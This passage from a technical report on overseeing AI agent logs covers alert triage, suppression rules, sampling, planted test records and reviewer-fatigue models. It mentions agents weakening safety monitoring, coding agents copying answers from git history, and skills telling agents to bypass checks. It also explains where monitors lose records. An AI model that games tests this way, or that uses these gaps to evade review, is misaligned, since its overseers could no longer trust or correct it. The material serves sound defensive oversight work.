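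After a month of learning, DeepCASE automatically labelled 87% of the events from the next four months. Analysts would still need to read examples from new groups and the events that fitted no group, but their reading would fall by 90.5% overall. DeepCASE rated 47 events too low, compared with tens of thousands when events were simply grouped by time.

The paper reports those 47 as less than 0.001% of cases, but the share is that small partly because most events were harmless. Among the roughly 35,000 events of medium risk or above, DeepCASE rated 44 too low, or 0.13%, which is still a good result. Some of the 47 were serious. DeepCASE classified the first sign of a backdoor called Bladabindi as harmless information, apparently because nothing suspicious had happened on that machine before. An agent hijacked on its first action of the day would be hard to detect for the same reason.

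DeepCASE rated events too high far more often than too low. It rated about 150,600 events as high risk, but only 2% of them belonged at that level or above. In its top category, confirmed attacks, 93% of the ratings were correct. The 90.5% saving applies only if analysts read none of the events in these top two categories. If they read all of them, the saving would fall to about 88%.

All of these error rates depend on the analysts' labels. An attack that nobody noticed during the five months counts as harmless in the data, so if DeepCASE dismissed it, the dismissal would be scored as correct.

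### A retest on 24.5 million alerts

A later test of DeepCASE was less favourable, and suggests that a much simpler method should be tried first. In *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025) ran DeepCASE on 24.5 million alerts that a working SOC had collected from an educational institution in about five weeks. No real incident occurred in that time, so they added 616 alerts from ten replayed attacks.

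The researchers then repeated the test with noisy detection rules switched off. Two versions followed filters that the SOC itself had introduced, first a light one and later a more refined one. In the last version, the researchers took filters that the SOC had applied to single machines and extended them to every machine. The table counts an alert as reaching a person if DeepCASE labelled it an incident or could not classify it.

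| Rules switched off | Harmless alerts left in the data | Harmless alerts reaching a person | Attack alerts reaching a person | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 million | 104,316 | 612 | 0.6% |
| Light filter | 3.4 million | 192,843 | 609 | 0.3% |
| Refined filter | 218,000 | 23,912 | 615 | 2.5% |
| Filters extended to all machines | 78,000 | 11,703 | 615 | 5.0% |

Without any filter, DeepCASE recognised two attack alerts, dismissed three and could not classify the other 610 (99.2%). Unclassified alerts go to an analyst, so only the three dismissed alerts were lost. However, the analyst would have had to find the 610 among 104,000 harmless ones. At the same false-alarm rate, the example fleet's reviewers would receive about 540 harmless records a day.

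Light filtering removed more than 80% of the harmless alerts from the data, yet nearly doubled the number that reached a person. With the heaviest filtering, DeepCASE recognised 72% of the attack alerts by itself.

The heaviest filter alone, without a neural network, would have left 78,000 harmless alerts and all of the attack alerts, which is a shorter list than DeepCASE produced from the unfiltered data. A company with a noisy agent log should therefore correct its worst rules before buying software to rank the results.

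The test has limits that favour both methods. The researchers copied some attack alerts from the test data into the training data, because DeepCASE would otherwise have had no examples to learn from. They say their results compare levels of filtering and do not predict how DeepCASE would perform in use. Ten attacks are also too few to show that the switched-off rules were useless, since an eleventh might have set off one of them and no other rule.

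### Methods designed for agent logs

Ndichu and colleagues surveyed alert screening and found that only a small share of the 87 core studies had evidence from production or the field. Methods for agents are newer still, but some address problems that network tools do not have.

An agent can do the steps of a job in different orders. In an example from *TraceAegis* (2025), a medical agent helping a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress may consult either orthopaedics or psychiatry first. A baseline that stored whole sequences would treat whichever order it had not seen as abnormal. *TraceAegis* instead extracts short runs of tool calls that stay the same across normal sessions, and checks whether a new session is built from these runs in a permitted structure. In a coding agent, reading a file before editing it could be one such run.

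To score a whole session, a detector must combine the scores of its steps. Naagarajan and Streif, whose detector learns from successful runs, give a run the score of its least normal step. An average would hide that step. If 49 actions have a rarity of 0.15 and one has 12.3, the average is only about 0.4. The maximum keeps the odd action visible, but a long session has more chances to contain one, so a team should compare sessions of similar length.

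Looking for rare records also misses misbehaviour that is common. Some coding agents under test ran `git log`, an ordinary command that lists a project's past changes, to copy the correct answer from the project's history. *Hodoscope* (2026) compares groups of sessions to find such cases, such as sessions from different models on the same task. It summarises each tool call without the details of the task, places similar summaries close together on a map, and marks the regions where one group is much denser than another. A person then inspects the actions in those regions. After a model update, a company could compare this week's agents with last week's in the same way. The method needs no list of known misbehaviour, but it can't reveal misbehaviour that is equally common in all the groups.

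### Suppression rules and the people who write them

Suppression removes routine records from the list instead of moving them down it, as ranking does. Ndichu and colleagues describe blanket suppression rules as a way to cope with too many alerts, but one that leaves blind spots for skilled attackers. It is easiest to see how such rules come about in the closely related work of managing detection rules. Switching off a noisy detection rule also keeps its alerts from the reviewer, and it leaves no alert to search later.

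For *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 people in nine organisations who write or change detection rules. All 17 judged a rule by how many alerts it raised, and 16 mentioned its false alarms. Only three named missed attacks as a main concern. Teams notice a flood of alerts within minutes but may never discover a missed attack, so almost all the pressure is to make rules raise fewer alerts. One analyst said the team would turn off a rule that "doesn't let us sleep at night".

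The SOC's own analysts write some of the rules, and outside companies sell others in sets of tens of thousands. A SOC that buys a set can usually only switch off a bad rule, because the next update would undo any correction. One supplier added a rule that flagged an outdated file-sharing protocol. Attackers can exploit the protocol, but many companies still used it for ordinary work, and a member of the SOC said the resulting flood of alerts "broke everything".

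Rules also go out of date. One analyst found three- or four-year-old addresses of attackers' servers in a paid rule set, long after the attackers had moved on. Checking old rules takes a lot of work because somebody has to assess each one by hand, so organisations with small sets written for one client removed them most readily. Interviewees most often suggested better documentation, such as a history of changes to each rule. One wanted a dashboard showing who should be cleaning up their rules.

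Stale suppression rules are more dangerous than stale detection rules, which mostly waste time. A stale suppression rule keeps hiding records after the reason for hiding them has gone. Suppose a team hides the uploads of a nightly backup agent. A year later, the company replaces the agent but forgets to delete its login details, and an attacker uses them to copy the database. If the rule is still active, reviewers will not see the attacker's uploads.

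| Part of the rule | A rule likely to cause trouble | A safer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Any | The nightly backup agent |
| Action | Any database command | `pg_dump`, which copies a database |
| Target | Any | The company's backup store |
| Reason | "Noise" | Nightly backup, approved by the database team |
| Owner | None | The head of the database team |
| Expiry date | None | 1 March 2027 |

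The owner is the person who will know when the backup changes. An expiry date is useful because people forget to delete rules. If nobody renews this rule, the records come back into view, and the reviewers spend a few minutes on them and may learn that the job no longer has an owner. With 60 rules that each last 90 days, the team would renew about five a week.

A narrow scope adds less reading than one might expect. In Teuwen and colleagues' data, the SOC's refined filter, parts of which applied only to single machines, removed 98.9% of the harmless alerts. Extending those parts to every machine raised the figure to 99.6% but meant losing the affected rules everywhere. The narrower filter would be the better choice for a company with little time to review rules.

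Before a suppression rule takes effect, its author can run it over the last month of stored records and read some of the records it would have hidden. Random checks of hidden records can continue afterwards. A second person should approve any rule that covers more than one agent, because the reviewer with the longest queue has the strongest motive to write a broad rule.

### Records that never arrive

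None of these methods can group or rank a record that is missing from the log. Hassan and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot change or delete the log, and rely on other systems to guarantee this. That assumption is unsafe for agents that can edit settings on the machines they run on. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

The baselines described above can reveal a gap if the team watches for low counts as well as high ones. A gate that averages 40 firings a day will almost never have a day with none, so a silent day is a reason to check the connection at once. A gate that averages two a day will be silent about one day in seven by chance, so for quiet gates the software can send a short test record, called a heartbeat, every few minutes and raise an alarm when several in a row fail to arrive.

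These checks detect a complete stop more easily than the loss of one record. To find single missing records, the team can match each accepted command with its result, but many gaps have ordinary causes. If the fleet accepts 90,000 commands a day and crashes lose the results of 0.1% of them, reviewers will have 90 gaps to explain, almost half of their daily capacity. Grouping the gaps by machine and time would let reviewers see each crash as one line. An ungrouped gap, or one that follows a change of permission mode, should rank near the top.

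The best evidence comes from a second record that the agent does not control. Wang and colleagues distinguish logging built into the agent's own software from logging at a boundary, such as the gateway its traffic passes through. If the gateway counts 3,003 uploads on a day when the agent's log has 3,000, three records are missing from the log, and the gateway's entries give the times and destinations of those uploads. The comparison should run under an account that no agent can use, and no suppression rule should apply to its results.

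## Sampling: what reviewing a fraction of the log can establish

Grouping, ranking and suppression leave most of an agent log unread. A team can check the unread part by having reviewers read a random sample of it, but a small sample reveals very little about rare events.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a share p of all records are anomalies. Each randomly chosen record is then routine with probability 1 − p, and the chance that n of them include at least one anomaly is:

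1 − (1 − p)^n

In the example fleet, p is 1 in 10,000, so a random sample of 200 records has a 2% chance of including any of the day's ten anomalies. The reviewers would have to read about 6,900 records for a 50% chance of finding one, and about 30,000 for a 95% chance.

On 98 days out of 100, the sample would contain no anomalies, and the team might conclude that there are none. The *rule of three* guards against this mistake. If n random records contain no anomalies, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most about 3/n. This follows from the formula above, because at a rate of 3/n, a sample of n records would be clean only about 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

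| Clean records read | Days of reading | Highest plausible rate | Anomalies the fleet could still have each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 5,000 | 25 | 0.06% | 60 |
| 30,000 | 150 | 0.01% | 10 |

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean records. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every anomaly they read. If they miss 30%, as radiologists did with the cancers that researchers added to their ordinary work, the number rises to about 43,000.

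The upper bound is not a best guess, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that a cautious bound can backfire when someone uses it in a later calculation. If the fleet's team used the 1.5% from one clean day as the base rate when setting the detector's criterion, it would be treating anomalies as 150 times as common as they are. With a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector would flag about 3,000 firings a day instead of 60.

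Winkler and his co-authors prefer to use Bayes' rule to combine the sample with everything the team already knows, such as its past incidents. Starting assumptions meant to be neutral are a poor substitute for this knowledge because they can give conflicting answers. After 200 clean records, two common choices give average estimates of 0.5% and 0.25%, both far above the fleet's true rate.

### Measuring a class that the team treats as routine

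Sampling is more useful when the class of records is small or the problem is common. Suppose a suppression rule hides 500 firings a day, and reviewers read a random sample of 300 records hidden in the past month, which takes a day and a half. If all 300 are routine, the team can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the hidden firings are anomalies, or five a day. If the 300 routine records came from the whole log instead, the team could only be 95% confident that there are at most 1,000 anomalies a day.

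If six of the 300 turned out to matter, the estimate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 4.3%. This is imprecise but enough to justify withdrawing the rule.

The precision of an estimate depends almost entirely on how many records the reviewers read, not on how many exist. For this reason, OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* can say that 1% or less of a busy system's data often represents the rest very accurately. This is true of common properties, such as the share of commands that fail, but a 1% sample of the fleet's daily log is 1,000 records and would include an anomaly on only about one day in ten.

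The most common kinds of record also make up most of a simple random sample. In *stratified sampling*, the team divides the log into groups, called strata, and reads at least a set number of records from each. The strata could be gates, agents or the groups that suppression rules hide. The team can then read enough records from a gate that produces few of them to learn something about it.

Reviewing a larger share of some groups than others distorts the totals unless the team corrects for it. Each reviewed record must count for all the records it represents, so its weight is one divided by its chance of selection. A record with a 25% chance of selection counts as four. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* calls this weight the "adjusted count".

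Suppose the team wants to know how often its rules permit an action that the rule's author never meant to allow. Most of these accidental permissions are harmless, so there can be far more of them than the ten anomalies, but they show where an anomaly could pass unnoticed. The reviewers spend two days reading 400 records from one day's log.

| Group | Firings | Records read | Weight | Accidental permissions found | Estimated total |
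|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow allow rules | 90,000 | 200 | 450 | 1 | 450 |
| Broad allow rules | 9,000 | 100 | 90 | 12 | 1,080 |
| Suppressed records | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| All | 100,000 | 400 | | 33 | 1,730 |

Without weights, 33 finds in 400 records would suggest that 8% of all firings are accidental permissions. The weighted estimate is 1.7%. Such an estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it would equal the true total on average over many samples, but the estimate from a single sample can be well off. The one find under the narrow rules adds 450 to the estimated total, which would have been 1,280 with no find there and 2,180 with two. The difference between the groups is much clearer than the total, and the broad rules are the obvious place to start.

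Sanko and Tian (2026) used this method in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* to study agent skills, which are reusable instruction files. Some skills contain lines that loosen oversight by telling an agent to act without asking or to bypass a check. They searched 1.5 million skills for 36 phrase patterns and sorted the matching lines into categories, which ranged from 5,266 distinct lines to about 247,000. They then drew 1,600 lines, with roughly equal numbers from each category. A simple random sample of that size would have included only about ten lines from the smallest category. After weighting the results by category size, they estimate that 13.3% of the matching lines loosened oversight (95% confidence interval 11.7% to 15.0%).

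An agent log has some of the same difficulties. A few large code repositories contained many near-identical lines, so Sanko and Tian allowed at most two lines from each repository in a category. A similar cap per session would keep one script's forty retries from filling the sample, but the estimate would then describe distinct events rather than all records. The researchers also labelled all of the 500 most-copied lines. These made up 15% of all occurrences, but only three had turned up in the sample. A log team could read every record of a rare and important kind, such as a switch to bypass mode, and give each a weight of one.

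Weighting cannot correct for records that had no chance of selection. The 13.3% does not cover lines that matched none of the 36 patterns, and a sample of a log does not cover actions the agent never logged.

### Sampling by risk score

A team can make each record's chance of selection proportional to its risk score instead of using fixed groups. Reviewers then see more anomalies than in a uniform sample, and the weights still correct the estimated total number of anomalies for the unequal chances of selection.

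Anomalies with low scores make this method's estimates unreliable. Suppose a hijacked agent's upload to a permitted site has a 1 in 20,000 chance of selection. It will be absent from nearly every sample, and the estimate will be too low. If it is selected, it will count as 20,000 anomalies. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same difficulty in estimating how often language models fail. If the sampling scheme gives too little probability to some failures, the weights can become so large that the estimate collapses.

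Giving every record a minimum chance of review limits the damage by capping the weights. If the fleet's team draws 20 of the 200 records it reviews each day at random from the whole log, no weight can exceed 5,000. These draws replace the 20 lowest-scoring records in the usual queue. With the detector described earlier, each of those has a little over a 0.5% chance of being an anomaly, so the team would miss about one more anomaly every nine days.

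A team that wants to find a problem rather than measure it should search for it directly. In all three of *Hodoscope*'s tests of group comparison, the first confirmed issue was among the first four actions the method picked. But each action's probability of being picked was unknown, so nobody can weight these actions to estimate how common the issue is.

### Deciding before or after the outcome is known

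When reviewers read a sample, the rest of the log stays in storage, but software that traces large computer systems often samples earlier and discards whatever it doesn't select. A *trace* is the record of one request from start to finish, which for an agent could cover a user's request and every tool call that followed.

*Head sampling* decides whether to keep a trace as early as possible, typically by choosing a fixed percentage at random. *Tail sampling* decides after all or most of the trace has arrived, so it can, for example, keep every trace that contains an error. OpenTelemetry describes head sampling as simple and efficient, but warns that it can't guarantee that every trace with an error is kept.

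Nothing at the start of a task shows whether the agent will do something harmful at the end. If the fleet kept 1% of its tasks by head sampling, it would discard about 99% of its anomalies before anyone knew of them. Many systems keep even less. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) notes that Jaeger, a widely used tracing tool, keeps 0.1% by default and that some companies keep as little as 0.001%. In the system that *Mint* (2024) studied, about 27% of engineers' searches for a trace failed under the existing sampling method.

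Tail sampling helps only if the software waits long enough before deciding which traces to keep. According to OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026), its tool decides after 30 seconds by default and holds up to 50,000 traces in memory. When the memory is full, it drops the oldest trace, even if undecided. Records that arrive after a decision can't change it while the decision is still stored. An agent may work for hours, so the tool could discard a task because its first 30 seconds looked ordinary, then also discard the record of a harmful upload ten minutes later. If the decision were no longer stored by then, the tool would evaluate the upload without the earlier records.

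The software also needs rules for recognising what to keep. Typical rules look for errors and slow responses, so they would miss a hijacked agent's quick, successful upload to a permitted site. Hindsight, a system built by Zhang and colleagues, has a similar weakness. Each machine briefly holds all its trace data in memory, and Hindsight collects the data only when a program detects a symptom of trouble. This avoids much of the overhead of tail sampling, which needs about 100 times the collecting capacity of head sampling at 1%. But new data may overwrite the old within tens of seconds, so an anomaly with no detectable symptom is lost.

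A possible compromise is to keep part of every trace. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) chooses which steps of a trace to keep, while *Mint* stores the common pattern of every trace and filters the details that vary. Filtering those details is risky for an oversight log because they include the command and its destination.

The example fleet does not need to discard any records. OpenTelemetry suggests considering sampling at 1,000 or more traces a second and advises against it at tens of small traces a second or fewer. The fleet's 100,000 firings a day average just over one a second. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* advises against sampling the traces of agent calls. A larger operator that has to discard records should store the chance of selection for each record it keeps, which OpenTelemetry now supports, because nobody can correct the counts later without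 it.

### Planting events with known answers

All of these estimates include only the anomalies that reviewers recognise. To learn how many reviewers miss, a team can plant test anomalies in the review queue and record how many they report. Anthropic used this method in its study of permission prompts, and many airports use it every day. Schwaninger and Wales note that the principle predates airport screening, citing the psychologist Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors.

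Airports call the practice *threat image projection*. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of 1% to 4% of real bags. When a screener reports a suspicious item, the machine immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the false image.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the results with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose score on the projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. The scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners, but they are less reliable as a measure of how many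 real threats screeners catch, because screeners found 79% of the covert items and a larger share of the projected ones.

Projected threats can be too easy to find. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images. They judged 34% unrealistic, after adjustment for the extra missed images in the sample. A typical complaint was that the threat was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share judged unrealistic was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats in a bag. A planted log record also needs a believable context, including a user request and ordinary commands before it. A past incident with the names changed will probably be more convincing than an invented one.

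Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. Buser and colleagues studied an airport that replaced at least 10% of its test images each year. The average score rose over the four years. The screeners may have become better at finding threats or more familiar with the images, and it isn't possible to tell which from the data.

Scoring an individual screener reliably takes many tests. For most of the period, about 100 per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. When a score affects someone's job, Buser and colleagues advise a reliability of at least 0.8, which required 214 tests on average.

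The fleet's team could plant four test records a day, or 2% of its queue. After 25 working days, it would have 100 results. If the reviewers had caught 70 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the team's hit rate would be about 60% to 78%. With five reviewers, each would need about six months to see 100 tests. Reading four planted records a day in place of real ones would also mean missing about one more real anomaly every seven weeks.

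Buser and colleagues had no usable false-alarm data, so they could not calculate d′. A log team can collect this data by also planting harmless records that look odd.

Planted events can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 290 people labelled images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. A third of the images had known answers, and people got immediate feedback on those. The cancerous share of the other images stayed at 20%. When the researchers raised the cancerous share of the known-answer images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancers among the other images but raised more false alarms. That shift may be welcome if reviewers have become too reluctant to report anomalies, but a hit rate measured this way may not last once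 the planting stops.

Known answers can also improve an audit by several people. In the group where 20% of the known-answer images were cancerous, combining nine people's yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancers. Asking for probabilities instead and adjusting them with the known answers reduced this to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Adding readers does not help by itself when most of them miss the target. In a laboratory experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, individuals missed 51% of cancers when only 10% of the images were cancerous, and a majority vote of seven people did even worse.

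Planted records must not distort the log, so they are safest in the review queue alone. In the stored log, repeated test uploads would gradually lower their destination's rarity score, and a comparison with the network gateway's records would show a mismatch because the uploads never happened. The team also has to leave the tests out of its anomaly counts and its detector's training data.

The team should keep the list of tests where neither reviewers nor agents can read or change it. A visible label would reveal the test, and an attacker who could add the label to a real record could use it to hide that record. When a reviewer escalates a test, the software should identify it as a test before anyone disables an account or disconnects a machine.

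Reviewers can then use the measured hit rate to correct the sample estimates. If they find 12 accidental permissions in a sample and catch 80% of similar planted ones, the best estimate of the number in the sample is 15. If the planted ones were easier to spot than real ones, as at the airport, the true number is higher.

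## Simulation: setting the escalation threshold when reviewers tire

A team that plants test records in its queue may find that reviewers catch fewer of them towards the end of the day. The cost-based cut-off for flagging an event doesn't allow for this. If reviewers tire, each extra record takes up their time and also makes them worse at judging the records that follow.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect for a coding agent's gate. In the simulation, the gate let through a greater number of dangerous actions when it sent every action to a person than when it sent about two-thirds of them.

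### A reviewer who tires

Turan labelled 125 actions by hand: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. The set is deliberately hard, with 54 ambiguous actions (such as installing a software package), 23 disguised or hostile ones, and 12 that look alarming but are harmless. Fixed rules score the clear cases, and a language model (Claude Haiku) gives the others a risk score from 0 to 100. The gate allows any action that scores below the threshold and sends the rest to a person.

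| Correct label | Cost if the gate allows it | Cost if the gate sends it to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With these costs and a reviewer who never errs, sending the reviewer almost every action has the lowest total cost, partly because 83 of the 125 actions in the test set are "dangerous", meaning they need approval or blocking. In the example fleet, only one firing in 10,000 is an anomaly.

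Turan then replaces the perfect reviewer with one who tires:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the probability that the reviewer stops a dangerous action after ℓ reviews, and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before tiring. Each review beyond C lowers reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. For C = 25:

| Reviews so far | Calculation | Reliability |
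|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 − 0.02 × 0 | 100% |
| 50 | 1 − 0.02 × 25 | 50% |
| 65 | 1 − 0.02 × 40 | 20% |

A dangerous action can now get through because the gate allowed it or because a tired reviewer approved it. Raising the threshold makes the gate miss more of these actions, and lowering it makes the reviewer miss more. Turan tried many thresholds and found that the safest one always left some actions unreviewed.

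| Capacity (C) | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a reviewer capacity of C = 25, sending 80 actions for review stops about 12 more of the 83 dangerous ones than sending all 125. But capacity matters at least as much as the threshold. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 who sees everything lets through 39% of the dangerous actions, slightly less than a reviewer with a capacity of 25 at the best threshold. So a company might gain more from adding a second reviewer than from tuning the threshold.

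These percentages count all dangerous actions equally, although in the cost table, missing an action that should be blocked is ten times worse than missing one that needs approval. If a tired reviewer approves a deployment to a test server, the simulation records a failure, even though a fresh reviewer might have approved it too.

### How far to trust the simulation

Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve. The most doubtful part of the curve is its starting point, where a fresh reviewer stops every dangerous action. In Anthropic's study, the testers' refusal rate fell from 17% to 5%. Multiplying the whole curve by 0.17 doesn't change the safest share to send, because the catch rate falls by the same factor at every share. But it reduces the benefit of choosing that share. For C = 25, sending the safest share instead of everything stops an additional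 15% of the dangerous actions in the original model, but less than 3% after this change.

Tired people may also make the opposite error of raising false alarms. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. If a reviewer of AI agents changed in this way, they would refuse more safe actions, an error that Turan's model leaves out.

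The model also counts reviews but not the time between them, so 50 prompts in half an hour tire the reviewer as much as 50 spread over a day. It does not cover harm that lasts beyond one session. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of automated systems erodes the skills needed to oversee them. Their position paper does not measure this in log reviewers, but a reviewer who loses skill over months would not start each day at 100%.

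The labels are uncertain as well. Turan had language models play three reviewers (one cautious, one pragmatic and one focused on compliance) and label the same actions. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one called 45 safe. The majority label matched Turan's for 74% of the actions.

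Turan concludes that there is no single correct answer to whether an action is risky. That is plausible for many of these actions, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Turan gave the three models different attitudes to risk, which caused some of their disagreement. People at one company with a written policy might also agree more. Turan proposes a study with human reviewers to measure their agreement and the fatigue curve.

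### Why the order of review matters

Turan's result depends on the order in which the reviewer sees the actions. Suppose a reviewer reads the 80 highest-scoring actions, starting with the riskiest, and the team then lowers the threshold to add the other 45. The new actions go to the end of the list, so they can't tire the reviewer during the first 80. Any dangerous action among the 45, which the gate would otherwise have let through, now has at least a 20% chance of being stopped.

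In this model, extra low-risk reviews therefore do no harm if the reviewer reads the riskiest actions first. Sending every action for review is then the safest policy at any capacity, even if the risk scores are poor. Turan found the opposite, so the simulated reviewer must have read the actions in some other order.

Sorting helps more when the scores are accurate. If the 31 actions that should be blocked came first, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would miss 0.4 of them on average. In random order, with all 125 actions sent, the same reviewer would miss about 16.

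Haiku's scores put most actions in a sensible order, although some dangerous actions score so low that no useful threshold catches them all. Turan measures the ranking by the share of dangerous actions among those the gate allows, averaged over every proportion of actions it could allow. Haiku averages 0.374, and Claude Sonnet, a stronger model, averages 0.351. On this set, a perfect ranking would average about 0.30 and a random one about 0.66. *Headroom*, Turan's online demonstration, lets visitors move the threshold and see which of the 125 actions get through.

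To apply the same reviewer model to the example fleet, suppose five reviewers, each with a capacity of 25, share the alerts from the detector with a d′ of 3.6.

| Alerts a day | Reviews per person | Anomalies in the queue | Caught if read in order of arrival | Caught if riskiest are read first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 125 | 25 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 200 | 40 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
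| 430 | 86 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 7.8 |
| 1,009 | 202 | 9.0 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

If the team reads alerts as they arrive, it does best with about 160 a day. If it sorts them first, a longer queue never reduces the number of anomalies caught, but soon adds very little. Going from 200 alerts a day to 1,009 would catch one more anomaly every two or three days, and the reviewers don't have time to read that many alerts.

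### Sorted logs and live gates

Turan's warning applies to live gates and to teams that read their logs in time order. A live gate has to take requests as they arrive, because an agent is waiting for each answer, and nobody knows whether a more dangerous request will come later in the day. The warning does not apply to a team that sorts a stored log by risk and reads the riskiest records first.

However, sorting has the drawback that the agent has already acted by the time someone reads the log. A company can leave reversible changes for the next day's review, but it needs a live gate for actions such as sending data outside the company.

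A live gate can still save some of its reviewers' attention. If several requests are waiting, the software can show the riskiest first. It can also hold minor requests until a set time while the agent works on something else, or raise the escalation threshold as the reviewer handles more requests that day. Claude Code's session counter saves attention by calling a person only after repeated blocks. Any system that depends on human attention also has to allow for someone deliberately flooding it.

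### FALCON and DeCCaF

Turan does not claim to have invented any of these mechanisms, and credits in particular two earlier methods from *learning to defer*, a field in which researchers train a system to decide whether a person or an AI model should handle each case.

The method that accounts for fatigue is FALCON, by Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Its simulated expert improves during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

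accuracy after n cases = base + (peak − base) / (1 + e^(k × (n − m)))

The decline is half complete at m, and k sets how steep it is. One of the paper's examples has a peak of 100%, a base of 70% and a k of 0.1. In a session of 100 cases, m is 37.5, so accuracy is 85% after about 38 cases and 73% after 60.

FALCON counts the cases it sends to the person rather than the AI model. Training rewards it for each correct decision, whether the person or the model made it, and penalizes it if the share of cases sent to the person leaves a set range, such as 55% to 65%. FALCON can therefore learn that sending the person an easy case now may reduce accuracy on a hard one later. It suits a live gate because it decides where to send each case as it arrives.

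On a set of images in 100 categories, FALCON averaged 74.0% accuracy across different shares of human work, compared with 71.0% for the best older method. On three other image sets, the gain was 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points. The gain was larger when the simulated experts tired quickly.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a decline taken from real mammogram readers, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and FALCON again did best. But they applied that decline to a simulated expert sorting images of colon tissue, so no human reader worked with the system. The reward is also a problem for agent logs because it counts every correct decision equally. When anomalies are rare, a system that approved everything would receive nearly the full reward.

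FALCON also has to be trained on assumed fatigue curves. Mou and colleagues' system instead tracks whether the person's recent answers were right. They took accuracy curves from three real people whose performance at labelling images had changed over time. Their system was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a method that ignored time. When they replayed the labellers' real answers, the gains were similar, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

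Withholding all feedback about the person's answers lowered performance by at most 0.4 points, because the system had already learned each labeller's usual pattern in training. A company has no such pattern for a new reviewer, so it would depend more on feedback. Planted test records could supply some of that feedback. Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could misuse such results to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only to decide who handles a case.

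DeCCaF, by Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, treats capacity as a fixed limit on the number of cases each person can take. Within that limit, a person's accuracy does not change with workload. The system works in three steps:

1. A classifier estimates how likely each case is to be fraudulent.
2. Another model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that case correctly, based on the analysts' past decisions.
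3. A solver assigns a whole batch of cases at once, such as a day's work, so that the expected cost of errors is as low as possible and nobody exceeds their limit.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF with nine simulated analysts on bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent. It lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In one of the six test settings, where a miss cost about 88 times as much as a false alarm, it did no better than random assignment. The fleet's cost ratio could well be in that range, so a company should compare such a system with random assignment before paying for it.

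The method needs the whole batch before it starts, so it suits a stored log better than a live gate. It may also give the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose results will then look worse than a colleague's. Alves and colleagues suggest also giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison.

### Severity, probability and exposure

A risk score should combine how bad an action would be with how likely it is to go wrong. Engineers in safety-critical industries often estimate these separately. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts that practice to AI agents with three factors: severity, the damage a failure would do; probability, how likely it is to happen or recur; and exposure, how much of the system it affects and for how long.

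The four invented actions below show why the choice of factors matters. Severity is the harm to each affected agent's work, measured in false alarms. The last column is the product of the three factors.

| Action | Severity | Probability | Agents exposed | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the usual nightly database clean-up | 100 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.01 |
| Uploads a file to a site it has never used | 500 | 1% | 1 | 5 |
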